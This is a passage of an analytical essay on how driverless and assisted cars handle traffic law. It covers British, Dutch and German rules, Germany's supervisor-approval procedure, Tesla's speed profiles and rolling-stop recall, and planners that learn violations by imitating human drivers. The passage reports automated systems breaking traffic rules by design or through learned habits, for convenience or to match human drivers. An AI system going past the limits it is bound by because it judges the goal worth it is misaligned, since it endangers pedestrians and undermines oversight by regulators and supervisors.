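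The German government discussed almost exactly this case in its notes to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill on driverless cars. A stationary obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line or a ban on overtaking. The drivers behind it go around one after another, each checking that nothing is coming. The government wrote that these drivers are cooperating within the existing rules, especially section 6 of the road traffic regulations. But it then wrote that an automated car doing the same thing is "supposedly" breaking the rules, so it is unclear whether the government thought human drivers were allowed to cross or merely that nobody objected when they did. Either way, an automated car has to follow a special procedure before it can cross.

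These differences affect how designers should write a rulebook. In Britain, the lane-keeping rule should return zero when the car crosses the line to pass the van under rule 129, because the crossing is legal. If the rule returned the time spent over the line instead, a planner that ranked lawfulness above progress would wait behind the van even though it could legally pass. In California, the same crossing should count as a violation, and the ranking determines whether the car commits it. A single ranking could therefore produce different behaviour in the two places because the lane rule has different exceptions.

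### Where the British exception stops

Rule 129 is easy to apply to the van but harder to program. A program that checked only for a stationary vehicle and a clear road would also cross the double line to overtake a queue waiting at a red light. The word "necessary" presumably rules this out, since the queue will soon move. But before a program can apply that word, someone must decide how long a vehicle has to be stationary for passing it to be necessary.

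A taxi letting out a passenger falls somewhere between the two. In Britain, the one-minute delay threshold from the earlier example would be an interpretation of "necessary" as well as a choice about driving style, and a court might interpret the word differently.

The rule also covers only some kinds of obstacle. A fallen tree or a pile of sand can block a lane as completely as a van can, but neither is a stationary vehicle. A car programmed with only the listed exceptions would stay stuck behind the tree, where a human driver would probably go around it, even if passing the tree were no more dangerous than passing the van.

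Even the most precise part of the rule, the speed limit, can cause trouble. Suppose a cyclist speeds up from 9 to 11 mph while the car is overtaking. The car was allowed to cross when it began, but the cyclist is now too fast for the exception to apply. Dropping back may be more dangerous than finishing. A careful designer would have the car start overtaking only if the cyclist was well below 10 mph, a slightly stricter limit than the law sets, to keep the car lawful throughout the manoeuvre.

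### How legal priorities differ from a rulebook's

The difficulty of programming traffic law goes well beyond British road markings. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) refers to Prakken's study of Dutch traffic law, which examines the challenges that such rules create for automated cars. Dutch law is a useful example because it contains many explicit priorities:

- Traffic signs outrank general traffic rules, and temporary signs outrank permanent ones.
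- Traffic lights outrank signs about who must give way.
- If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies.
- Directions from police officers and other authorised officials outrank signs and rules.

If the list doesn't cover a conflict, a specific rule usually overrides a general one, and an act of parliament overrides a lower regulation. For example, traffic from the right normally has priority at a Dutch junction, but every driver must give way to a tram.

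Priorities among traffic laws work differently from those in a rulebook. When one legal rule overrides another, the overridden duty usually disappears. For example, Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible except in a motorway traffic jam, so a driver in the left lane of a jam has broken no rule. In a rulebook, a car that breaks a lower-priority rule to keep a higher-priority one has still committed a violation, and the planner still tries to keep that violation small. Designers need legal priorities to determine what counts as a violation and a rulebook to determine what the car should do if it can't avoid every violation.

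One way to program legal priorities is to write each exception into the rule that it limits. Three Dutch rules then become:

1. Keep to the right, unless the car is in a motorway traffic jam or an official directs it elsewhere.
2. In a motorway jam, the car may use another lane, unless an official directs it to keep right.
3. Follow the official's directions.

The program no longer has to work out which rule prevails, and an engineer can trace each lane change to a particular provision. But each new exception may require changes to several rules, so it is safer to keep a first version that follows the legislation's structure and have software generate the second from it. When the law changes, the engineer edits only the first version.

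Another approach keeps the rules separate and uses a logic in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes how Bhuiyan modelled the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in this way. The system combined the rules with information about the surroundings to decide whether overtaking was safe. Bhuiyan tested it on simulated scenes and asked experts to interpret the results.

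Neither method helps if the legislation doesn't establish which rule has priority. Dutch law has general rules on who goes first, but it also requires drivers carrying out special manoeuvres, such as reversing, pulling out or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. The legislation didn't make clear which should prevail when they conflicted, so a programmer would have had to guess. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the manoeuvring driver's duty overrides the other priority rules. A car that pulls out from behind the van must therefore give way to all other traffic.

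The most general Dutch rule is even harder to apply. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, and because it is in an act of parliament, it can override the detailed regulations. A driver stuck behind the van might argue that waiting impedes traffic, so the ban on crossing the line no longer applies. But almost any delay impedes someone, so if Article 5 always prevailed, it would cancel most lane markings whenever they were inconvenient. A person can see that the argument is stronger for a van that will be there all afternoon than for a briefly stopped taxi, but the text doesn't specify when a program should switch from obeying the line to crossing it.

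### Turning vague words into numbers

Traffic rules are more precise than most laws because drivers have to coordinate quickly, but they still contain many terms that require judgement. Dutch drivers, for example, may use the hard shoulder only in an "emergency", and they must give way to people who "move with difficulty". At a yellow light, they must stop unless they are so close that stopping is not "reasonably possible".

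To apply such a phrase to a yellow light, a designer might convert it into a number, such as a maximum braking rate. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 32 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² and about 19 m if it brakes at 5 m/s². If the car is 25 m from the line when the light turns yellow, it can stop only by braking at the higher rate. Two designers could both claim to follow the law and still program the car differently, because one who regards 3 m/s² as the reasonable maximum will have it drive on, while one who accepts 5 m/s² will have it stop.

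The car also needs a minimum sight distance to apply the British condition that the road must be clear. If it will spend 6 seconds over the line while passing the van, a vehicle approaching at 60 mph would cover about 160 m in that time. The car should be able to see at least that far beyond the point where it will return to its lane, plus a margin in case the approaching driver is speeding. If a bend hides the road after 100 m, the car can't establish that the road is clear enough to pass, even if it sees no traffic.

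A designer can deal with a vague word by choosing behaviour that clearly complies, without defining everything the word could mean. A car could brake early for yellow lights, keep off the hard shoulder except after a breakdown, and pass the van only with an unusually long view ahead. But a car that takes the cautious reading of every rule may obstruct traffic, as Google's car did at 24 mph. Governments and manufacturers could reduce the guesswork by agreeing on standard numbers, though they would still need to link each number to its legal rule so that engineers know what to update when the rule changes.

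Dutch court decisions on accident liability depend heavily on the facts of each case and produce few general rules that a car could apply while driving. They are also too few and too inconsistent for a machine-learning system to infer reliable rules from them. Developers could still use the decisions to design tests. For example, a Dutch court remarked that cyclists in Amsterdam often ride without lights in the dark, so a developer could test whether the car detects an unlit cyclist before it pulls out around the van.

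### When an official directs the car

In the Netherlands, a police officer's directions outrank road markings, so if an officer beside the van waves traffic across the line, drivers should cross. An officer can also make a driver stop on a junction that drivers normally have to keep clear.

In practice, recognising the officer is difficult. In 2014, Google's cars detected pedestrians only as moving columns of blurred pixels, so a car could avoid hitting a police officer without realising that the officer was waving for it to stop. Better sensors and software can distinguish uniforms and gestures, but the car also has to recognise who has authority to direct it. The van's driver may wave the car past exactly as a police officer would. That gesture might be useful evidence that the van won't move soon, but it doesn't legally allow the car to cross the line.

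If the car ignores a real officer, it may drive into the scene of an accident, but if it obeys anyone who waves, a prankster could send it into the oncoming lane. Even after it recognises the officer, the car has to check for oncoming traffic, because the officer's direction makes it legal to enter the oncoming lane, but not necessarily safe.

### Necessity is hard to grant in advance

Even where a traffic rule has no specific exception, Dutch law recognises a general principle that a person may commit an otherwise criminal act if it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. For example, this principle can excuse a driver who is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital and goes through a red light after checking that it is safe.

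The principle is deliberately open-ended because no legislature can list every emergency. It leaves courts to consider the facts afterwards, such as how serious the injury was, whether an ambulance was nearby, and how carefully the driver crossed the junction. They judge a single decision that the driver made under pressure.

Unlike a driver in an emergency, a car's designers may decide months earlier how thousands of cars will treat red lights when a passenger is injured. They have time to consider alternatives that a frightened driver might overlook, such as calling an ambulance or changing the route. If they program the car to go through the light, they have in effect written a new exception to the traffic code, which a court might not want to approve even if it excused a single journey.

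The car also has to verify that the emergency is real. If passengers could make it go through red lights by declaring an emergency, some would falsely declare one because they were late. Requiring a human dispatcher to confirm the injury would prevent some abuse, but the delay might cancel out the time saved by going through red lights.

A violation that avoids an imminent collision is easier to justify, because the car can partly measure the danger and the interest at stake is obvious. Gerdes's more recent position is that only the need to avoid a collision justifies an automated car breaking the law. This is in effect a narrow version of necessity, written in advance. It would let the car cross a double line to avoid a pedestrian, but it wouldn't help the injured passenger or get the car past the van.

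In one Dutch case, a roe deer ran out of a forest at night, and a driver swerved left and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. That seems fair for a person who had only a moment to react. It is less clear that a designer should program a car to swerve into the path of oncoming traffic in the same situation, since the designer can consider the other car's occupants in advance.

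Dutch courts are also reluctant to accept that an accident was beyond a driver's control. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner can escape civil liability only by proving force majeure, meaning that the driver was in no way to blame. Technical defects don't qualify, and unusual weather generally doesn't either. A pedestrian's mistake qualifies only if it was so improbable that a driver didn't have to allow for it, and suddenly crossing the road is usually not improbable enough. This rule covers compensation, not traffic offences, but the same approach would make it harder for a manufacturer to rely on necessity. The manufacturer can simulate pedestrians running into the road millions of times, so a court may expect it to have made the car slow down before an emergency arose.

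A legislature could add exceptions for some common cases, as Britain has for stationary vehicles. For the rest, it could let a person decide at the time, as Germany has done for driverless cars.

### Germany makes the car stop and ask

The research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, describes the country as a pioneer in legislating for automated driving. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires driverless cars in approved areas to be able to comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. If such a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state".

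The parliamentary transport committee defined that state more precisely in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The car stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lights. It must take account of the traffic and give passengers, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety. The government's original definition did not mention passengers or require the car to stop.

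The Act also creates the role of technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. For a car stuck behind the van, the procedure works as follows:

1. The car recognises that it can't continue without breaking traffic law, and stops.
2. It proposes one or more ways to continue, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor the data needed to assess them.
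3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a proposal.
4. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Halder and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a safety operator or an automated check approves a planned violation, but German law requires that a person approve it. In rulebook terms, lawfulness ranks above progress until the supervisor approves an exception.

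The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, even if the supervisor prescribes it, and must instead go into the minimal-risk state. Under the government's draft, the supervisor had to approve a manoeuvre once the car had displayed it and provided enough data to judge the situation. The committee's version requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre and approve it only if it doesn't endanger road safety. The change matters because a supervisor with a queue of stopped cars will be tempted to approve manoeuvres without assessing them.

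The government gave other examples of when a supervisor might help. A traffic light may be stuck on red, and the car needs permission to drive through. A car that has stopped on the hard shoulder may need to continue slowly to the next lay-by so that its passengers can get out. In both examples the car is already stationary or can stop safely, so there is time to ask the supervisor.

A car has no time to ask for approval when someone runs into the road. The government's notes exclude such sudden problems from the approval procedure, so the car must handle them itself. The Act requires it to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at risk and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people differently based on personal characteristics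 such as age or sex.

This fixes the top of the ranking by law, much as Censi and colleagues recommended, but it doesn't determine how a small risk to a person compares with certain damage to a parked car. Section 1e also doesn't expressly allow the car to cross a solid line to avoid a collision. The priority of human life strongly suggests that the car may do so, and it would be strange to require a system that prevents harm and then forbid it to swerve. The government decided against rules for individual dilemmas because any list would be incomplete.

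German law also prevents some conflicts by limiting where the cars can drive. If a car can't follow the rules at certain kinds of places, the authorities should not approve them as part of its operating area. The government mentions level crossings without barriers and roads next to field or forest tracks as possible examples. This works for permanent features of the road, but not for temporary obstacles such as a broken-down van, which can appear anywhere.

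### What approval does and doesn't settle

Sections 1e and 1f of the Act set out when a supervisor may approve a manoeuvre, but not whether approval makes crossing a solid line lawful. One interpretation is that it does, because parliament is unlikely to have created a supervisor to authorise offences. Another is that the supervisor should approve only manoeuvres that a human driver could already make lawfully, such as one covered by section 6 of the traffic regulations. The government's reference to "supposedly" breaking the rules fits the second interpretation better, but its example of driving through a stuck red light fits the first at least as well.

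The car's keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, and record data when the car changes lanes or swerves unexpectedly. The authorities can request this information when their duties require it. If the records showed dozens of approved crossings a week on one street, the authorities could change the markings or remove the street from the operating area.

The main practical weakness is the supervisor's workload. Suppose one person supervises 50 cars, each car needs help twice an hour, and each request takes a minute. That is 100 minutes of work every hour, so waiting times will keep growing. With one request per car every five hours, the same supervisor would be busy for only 10 minutes an hour. Improving the software therefore matters more than hiring supervisors, but a flood or a power cut could still leave many cars needing help at once. A car that loses its secure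 radio connection can't request help at all and must go into the minimal-risk state.

The supervisor must be a natural person rather than a company, because the government wanted to prevent a company's internal organisation from interfering with the supervisor's duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argues that companies should also be able to hold the role and divide its tasks among different people. That would make large fleets easier to run. But if one employee assesses the road, another approves the crossing and a third speaks to the passengers, it may be harder to establish who decided that the car should cross the line.

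These rules are still in use. Verkehrslexikon (2022) reproduces the regulation that implements them, with later changes. Parliament amended the regulation in May 2026, and it still applied to these driverless cars afterward.

German law treats a car with a driver on standby differently. Under the Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, the car's software must also be able to comply with the traffic rules, but the person who switches it on remains the driver. That person may look away from the road but must take over when the system prompts them, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer apply. If the system can't pass the van lawfully, it can hand control to the driver, who must then judge whether to cross the solid line, as any other driver would.

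## Driving as other people expect: written settings and imitation of human drivers

Other road users predict what a car will do from what drivers usually do, and in some situations most drivers break the law. In those situations, an automated car cannot both obey the law and drive as others expect. Three common examples are speeding along with the traffic, rolling through stop signs, and edging into gaps where another driver has priority. A car may do these things because its developer wrote a setting for them or trained a network on recordings of people who drove that way.

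### How people drive, and how risky it is

In *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, the Department for Transport (2025) reports that in free-flowing traffic, where drivers choose their own speed, 43 per cent of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, 44 per cent on motorways, and 9 per cent on single carriageways with the national speed limit. So a car that keeps to 30 mph is doing what most British drivers do on those roads. The share of cars speeding on 30 mph roads and motorways fell between 2018 and 2024, so driving customs also change.

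These figures don't show how dangerous speeding is. According to *89mph in a 20mph zone, 114mph in a 30mph*, an article on police speeding records, exceeding the speed limit was a factor in about a fifth of fatal collisions in Great Britain in 2024, and speed in a broader sense was a factor in 58 per cent. Comparing that fifth with the 43 per cent doesn't show that speeding is harmless, because the 43 per cent covers cars on clear stretches of one kind of road, while the fifth covers fatal crashes everywhere. Neither figure gives the risk of driving a mile at 35 mph instead of 30.

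The effect of speeding on crash severity is more certain because it follows from physics. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and two identical cars, one at 30 and one at 35, start braking equally hard at the same point. Braking takes the same energy out of both over the same distance, so where the slower car stops, the faster one is still going √(35² − 30²), or about 18 mph. A car that started at 33 mph would still be going nearly 14. If the slower car stops just short of a pedestrian, the faster car would therefore hit that pedestrian at a speed well above the few miles per hour by which it broke the limit.

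Drivers come to a full stop at stop signs much less often than they keep to the speed limit. They stop more often when there is cross traffic, so researchers often count only those who stop when nothing forces them to. AZ Bike Law's *Stop Sign Compliance*, a blog post on cycling and the law, collects four such studies, with rates of 1, 4.6, 15 and 24 per cent. The 15 per cent figure comes from Feest's *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), a Californian study in which another 58 per cent of drivers rolled through at 2 to 10 mph. The 1 per cent figure comes from four residential junctions where the signs were meant to discourage speeding and through traffic.

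More recent counts are higher but include more kinds of traffic. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. About 24 per cent stopped fully, 71 per cent rolled, and 5.5 per cent did not stop at all. In Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for cyclists, worked with a company that makes traffic cameras, and chose sites where residents had raised safety concerns, so its figure may be too high for ordinary intersections.

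There is little good evidence on whether rolling through stop signs is dangerous. NBC Connecticut looked for figures on crashes at stop-sign intersections and found little research. Bicycle Colorado cites 401 intersection crashes that drivers caused in 2024, which injured 85 people and killed three. But the total includes red-light crashes, and it doesn't separate drivers who rolled at 3 mph from those who never slowed down.

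The best evidence in favour of rolling through stop signs is a 2000 report by Stokes and colleagues, quoted by AZ Bike Law. They concluded that ignoring stop signs was not the main cause of crashes at rural two-way stops. In most of those crashes, a driver pulled out onto the major road and accelerated too slowly to avoid being struck. This is fairly reassuring about rolling, at least where there are few pedestrians, but it suggests that the third habit, edging into gaps, is more dangerous.

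Edging in is harder to count because it is wrong only if the other driver has to slow down too much. Suppose a car pulls out from a standstill 80 m ahead of one travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). To avoid contact, the first car's acceleration and the second car's braking must add up to at least 20² ÷ (2 × 80), or 2.5 m/s². If the first car accelerates at 2 m/s², the second needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s². If the first car hesitates and accelerates at only 1 m/s², the second has to brake at 1.5 m/s², three times as hard. Confident acceleration therefore helps once the car has pulled out, but it can't make up for too small a gap. With a gap of 40 m, the total doubles to 5 m/s², and even if the first car accelerates at 2 m/s², the other driver has to brake at 3 m/s².

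### Surprised followers and blocked streets

The usual safety argument for driving like everyone else is that unusual behaviour causes rear-end crashes. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may be looking left for traffic when it stops. If this happens often, a fleet that strictly obeys the law should have a worse record on rear-end crashes than on other kinds.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash counts next to a benchmark for human drivers. These are some of the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

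| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle into the back of another | 102 | 57 | −44% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |

Rear-end crashes fell least. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, including types not shown in this table, against about a sixth of the benchmark. That fits the argument that cautious driving surprises the drivers behind, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a car can avoid most of its own mistakes but can do little about a distracted driver behind it. The counts don't show which vehicle struck which, or how Waymo's cautious software compares with its more assertive software. Even if caution did cause some rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars were no worse than human drivers in this category.

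The argument about blocked traffic is supported by less data but is easier to believe. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a regular passenger said that her taxi once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown for this reason. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without making them more assertive.

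### Whose expectations count

Road users have different expectations. The driver behind may expect a car to roll through a stop sign, while a pedestrian about to step off the kerb expects it to stop. Bicycle Colorado argues that pedestrians and cyclists rely on drivers to stop fully and look. One San Francisco pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front on a crosswalk. Many human drivers do this, but it surprised him because he was used to Waymos that didn't. People form separate expectations of automated cars, so an automated car that starts to drive more like a human can surprise them.

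When a pedestrian and the driver behind expect different things from a self-driving car, the likely harm is a reason to give more weight to the pedestrian's expectation. A pedestrian who misjudges a rolling car may be seriously hurt, whereas a rear-end collision from misjudging a lawful stop usually damages only a bumper. This reason is weaker on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians and a slow car may force others to change lanes around it.

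People who roll through stop signs differ in how slowly they go and where they look, but cars in a fleet run the same software. If it misjudges one kind of junction, every car misjudges it until the developer notices. The developer can then correct all the cars at once, which no one can do for human drivers. At the four residential junctions that AZ Bike Law mentions, the share of drivers who came to a full stop fell from about 37 per cent to 1 per cent over 17 years.

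Cars that match the speed of surrounding traffic can also raise it. Suppose half the drivers on a road keep to the 30 mph limit and half drive at 36, for an average of 33. If cars that match the average speed around them replace the lawful half, they start at 33 mph. That raises the average to 34.5, so they speed up again, and they settle only at 36, the speed of the drivers who were already speeding. Real software doesn't simply follow an average, but a car that takes its speed from others no longer slows the traffic behind it as a car keeping to the limit would.

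### Speed profiles and assertive taxis

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has had written settings for speeding for some time. In its manual for older cars, Tesla describes a percentage by which the system may exceed the detected speed limit if that is necessary "to match the flow of traffic". The driver chooses the percentage. In newer versions, the driver instead chooses one of five speed profiles, described in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual:

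| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the description of Tesla's Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. Tesla introduced Sloth and Mad Max in October 2025. In the release notes (Tessie, *Version 2025.32.8.20*), the company wrote that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed", that the car's speed may differ from the limit, and that the driver is responsible for it at all times. The same update made the scroll wheel select a profile instead of a precise maximum speed. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World) criticizes this change for removing a safety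 feature. Drivers could no longer set the car to exactly 5 mph over the limit, and those who wanted to stay under it had to choose Sloth.

Early users of Tesla's Mad Max mode reported speeds of up to 85 mph, 5 mph more than in Hurry mode, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD 14.1.2 with Faster, More Assertive ‘Mad Max’ Mode* (2025). A speed of 85 mph is above the limit on almost every American road. ArenaEV's *Tesla's "Mad Max" mode returns, stirring excitement and concern* cites reports that the mode rolls through stop signs, while the fan site TeslaMagz says it stops fully, and neither gives a count. TeslaMagz also quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who said the mode was for "when you're late to your flight, or to pick your kid from school". Those are reasons of convenience, and the argument that a car should match the flow of traffic for safety doesn't apply to a mode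 meant for overtaking it.

NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information. In a statement that Reuters obtained and SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* repeats, the agency said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for complying with traffic laws. That person is responsible because FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, but Tesla still chose the maximum speed.

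Waymo's cars have no driver to hold responsible, and their passengers don't select a driving style. Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it designs them to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules can conflict. His example was the blocked lane, where a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. A human stuck behind a delivery truck would go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

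California's rule against blocking traffic exempts drivers who go slowly to obey the law, so the conflict is weaker there than Ludwick suggested. The manoeuvre may well be sensible, but it appears to be a violation that the company chose and publicly defended.

Some of what people noticed in 2025 may not have been part of this change. In September, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn beneath a sign forbidding it, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. Another resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign. Waymo says its cars are supposed to stop fully, and Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) says the company had adjusted its cars' programming, which does not show how much of the change engineers wrote as rules and how much the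 cars learned from examples.

### Violations that nobody wrote

A network can learn to drive by imitation. Developers show it scenes from recordings of people driving. The network predicts what the driver did next in each scene, and the training program adjusts it to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't refer to traffic law, so the network learns to drive lawfully only to the extent that the recorded drivers did.

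Suppose a quarter of the drivers in the recordings stop fully at a stop sign and the rest roll through at 4 mph. If the network predicts a single speed and is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the average, 3 mph. The car then never stops, although a quarter of the recorded drivers did. Other networks predict a probability for each possible movement and would give a full stop 25 per cent, but a car that always took the most likely movement would still roll through every time.

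Tesla's software moved towards imitating human drivers. In August 2023, Elon Musk and Elluswamy demonstrated a version in which a network had replaced most of the written driving code. InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* quotes Musk as saying that the previous version had over 300,000 lines of C++ and the new one "basically none". At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5 per cent of people in Tesla's data stop. This is lower than any rate in the roadside studies, possibly because Tesla defined stopping more strictly. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched city driving to a network first, and highway driving at the end of September 2024.

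In *Article 39*, a page about approval in Europe, Tesla says the network's learned behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It also calls the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla was referring to a technical regulation for driver assistance, not to the traffic code, but anyone checking the car against the traffic code has a similar problem, because there is no line about rolling stops to find or delete.

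Research planners show the same effect with speed. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in over 10 per cent of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving. In one scene where the human driver exceeded the speed limit, two well-known planners trained on such recordings did too.

### Correcting a learned planner

The most direct remedy is to change the training examples by discarding recordings of rolling stops, giving full stops more weight, or producing new examples. InsideEVs reports that Tesla "artificially trained the system" for stop signs. At Elluswamy's rate of 0.5 per cent, a developer who kept only full stops would need two million recorded approaches to obtain 10,000 examples. Many of those drivers may have stopped because another car was coming, and the network could then learn to stop for cars instead of signs.

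*TrafficSignBench* (2026) avoids the shortage by using trajectories from a program that obeys the signs. It retrains an existing planner on 29,462 such trajectories, giving extra weight to the moments when a sign should change what the car does. It also gives the planner a memory of the sign currently in force, because a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. A planner that imitates examples but sees only the present scene can't follow a rule set by an earlier sign, however good the examples are.

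Another remedy is to reward compliance. Tang and colleagues trained a network to imitate human drivers, then had it generate several trajectories for each scene and scored them. A trajectory scores zero if the car crashes or leaves the road. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of terms such as comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. This is in effect a two-level ranking, because nothing can compensate for crashing or leaving the road, but a little speeding can be traded for progress.

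The training method they began with nearly lost that ranking. It compares each trajectory with the average for its scene and divides by the spread of scores in that scene. Take a scene with scores of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9, where two trajectories crash, and another with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92, where two are slightly less comfortable. After the division, both become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The network receives as strong a signal about comfort as about crashing, and since nearly 80 per cent of scenes had no safety violation, comfort and similar goals dominated. Tang and colleagues divided every scene by the same constant instead:

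| Score out of 100 | Imitation only | Rewards, standard method | Rewards, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |

The standard method made the planner obey the speed limit better but crash more. A company that checked only for speeding would have missed the extra collisions. With the constant divisor, speed compliance improved almost as much, collisions fell, and progress barely changed. The tests were simulations, but they suggest that much of the speeding the planner copied from human drivers had no benefit.

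Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, rewarded a planner for obeying three parts of Britain's Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users. The overall share of checks it passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent, but some kinds of check improved more. After imitation alone, the planner kept to a safe speed in only 43.6 per cent of icy scenes and never slowed when it should have given way to pedestrians. The best version passed every check of both kinds. Following distance hardly improved.

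The demonstrations came from a program driving in a simulator, so the results aren't evidence about bad human habits. The program reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, and a planner that copied it picked up its omissions. Dagda and colleagues also tested the planner with the same checks they had used as rewards, which gave it an advantage. Another network supplied the facts for those checks from camera images, so if it missed a pedestrian, the rule on pedestrians did not apply.

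The reward also added its terms together instead of ranking them, and one term penalised departures from the demonstrator's throttle and steering. When all three rules applied, obeying one more of them raised the reward by about 0.68, and a large enough change of throttle could lower it by more than that. The reward didn't count completing the journey. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, against about 30 per cent for the other two, and accelerated in 4 per cent, against about 10. Correcting a planner in this way can produce the passive driving that Waymo was trying to get rid of.

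A developer can also leave the network as it is and check what it proposes. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how well a car would keep German motorway rules, and a conventional planner used the predictions to score and choose between trajectories. This let the planner avoid violations that would occur beyond its planning horizon. Tang and colleagues added an existing rule-based correction step to their trained planner, which raised its overall score from 87.69 to 93.54 in one set of simulations with reactive traffic.

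An absolute check would leave the car stuck behind the van again, so the developer still needs a ranking or a list of exceptions.

### When a copied violation is deliberate

So far, a violation has counted as deliberate when the system's design selects or permits it. This is easy to establish for a written setting, such as Tesla's recalled rolling-stop feature or a driving profile with a higher maximum speed. Speeding in Tesla's Mad Max profile is deliberate even if a neural network picks the exact speed, because Tesla gave the profile that higher maximum.

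When a car learns a violation by imitating human drivers, the developer may not know about it at first. The violation is then closer to the BMW assistant's misread line, which nobody decided to cross. But Tesla knew by August 2023 that its network had learned from people who rarely stopped, since Elluswamy gave the figure during the demonstration.

Knowledge alone is too broad a test, though, because all developers release software with known faults. A car that misreads one sign in ten thousand doesn't do so deliberately just because its engineers have measured the rate. How the developer treats the violation matters more. A rolling stop is a defect if engineers record it as a failure, penalize it in training and release a fix when they have one. If they record it as good driving, or know about it and decide it isn't worth correcting, the design permits it, and it is as deliberate as a written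 exception.

A developer shouldn't be able to escape this test by not measuring rolling stops when the result is predictable. Dagda and colleagues retrained their planner several times, leaving out one rule from the reward each time, and found that each rule mainly affected the behaviour it described. A developer who trains a car on ordinary drivers and leaves stop signs out of both the rewards and the tests can therefore expect the car to roll through them. An investigator could look at which recordings the developer discarded, what the rewards penalized, and which test failures were serious enough to delay a release.

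By this test, Waymo's crossing of the double yellow line is deliberate, according to Ludwick's account. The U-turn in San Bruno probably wasn't deliberate, since the operator apologised and no one at Waymo has defended it. If Waymo's cars do sometimes roll through stop signs, that would be a defect as long as the company is trying to stop it, but it would become deliberate if Waymo found the pattern in its records and decided not to fix it.

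## Tesla's rolling-stop feature and its recall in 2022

Tesla programmed FSD Beta, the test version of its driver assistance software, to let cars break traffic law by rolling through some stop signs at up to jogging pace. It removed the feature in 2022 after two meetings with NHTSA. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the agency, describes how the feature worked and lists the exact conditions for a rolling stop.

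### Seven conditions for not stopping

The car rolled through an intersection only if all of these conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s).
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
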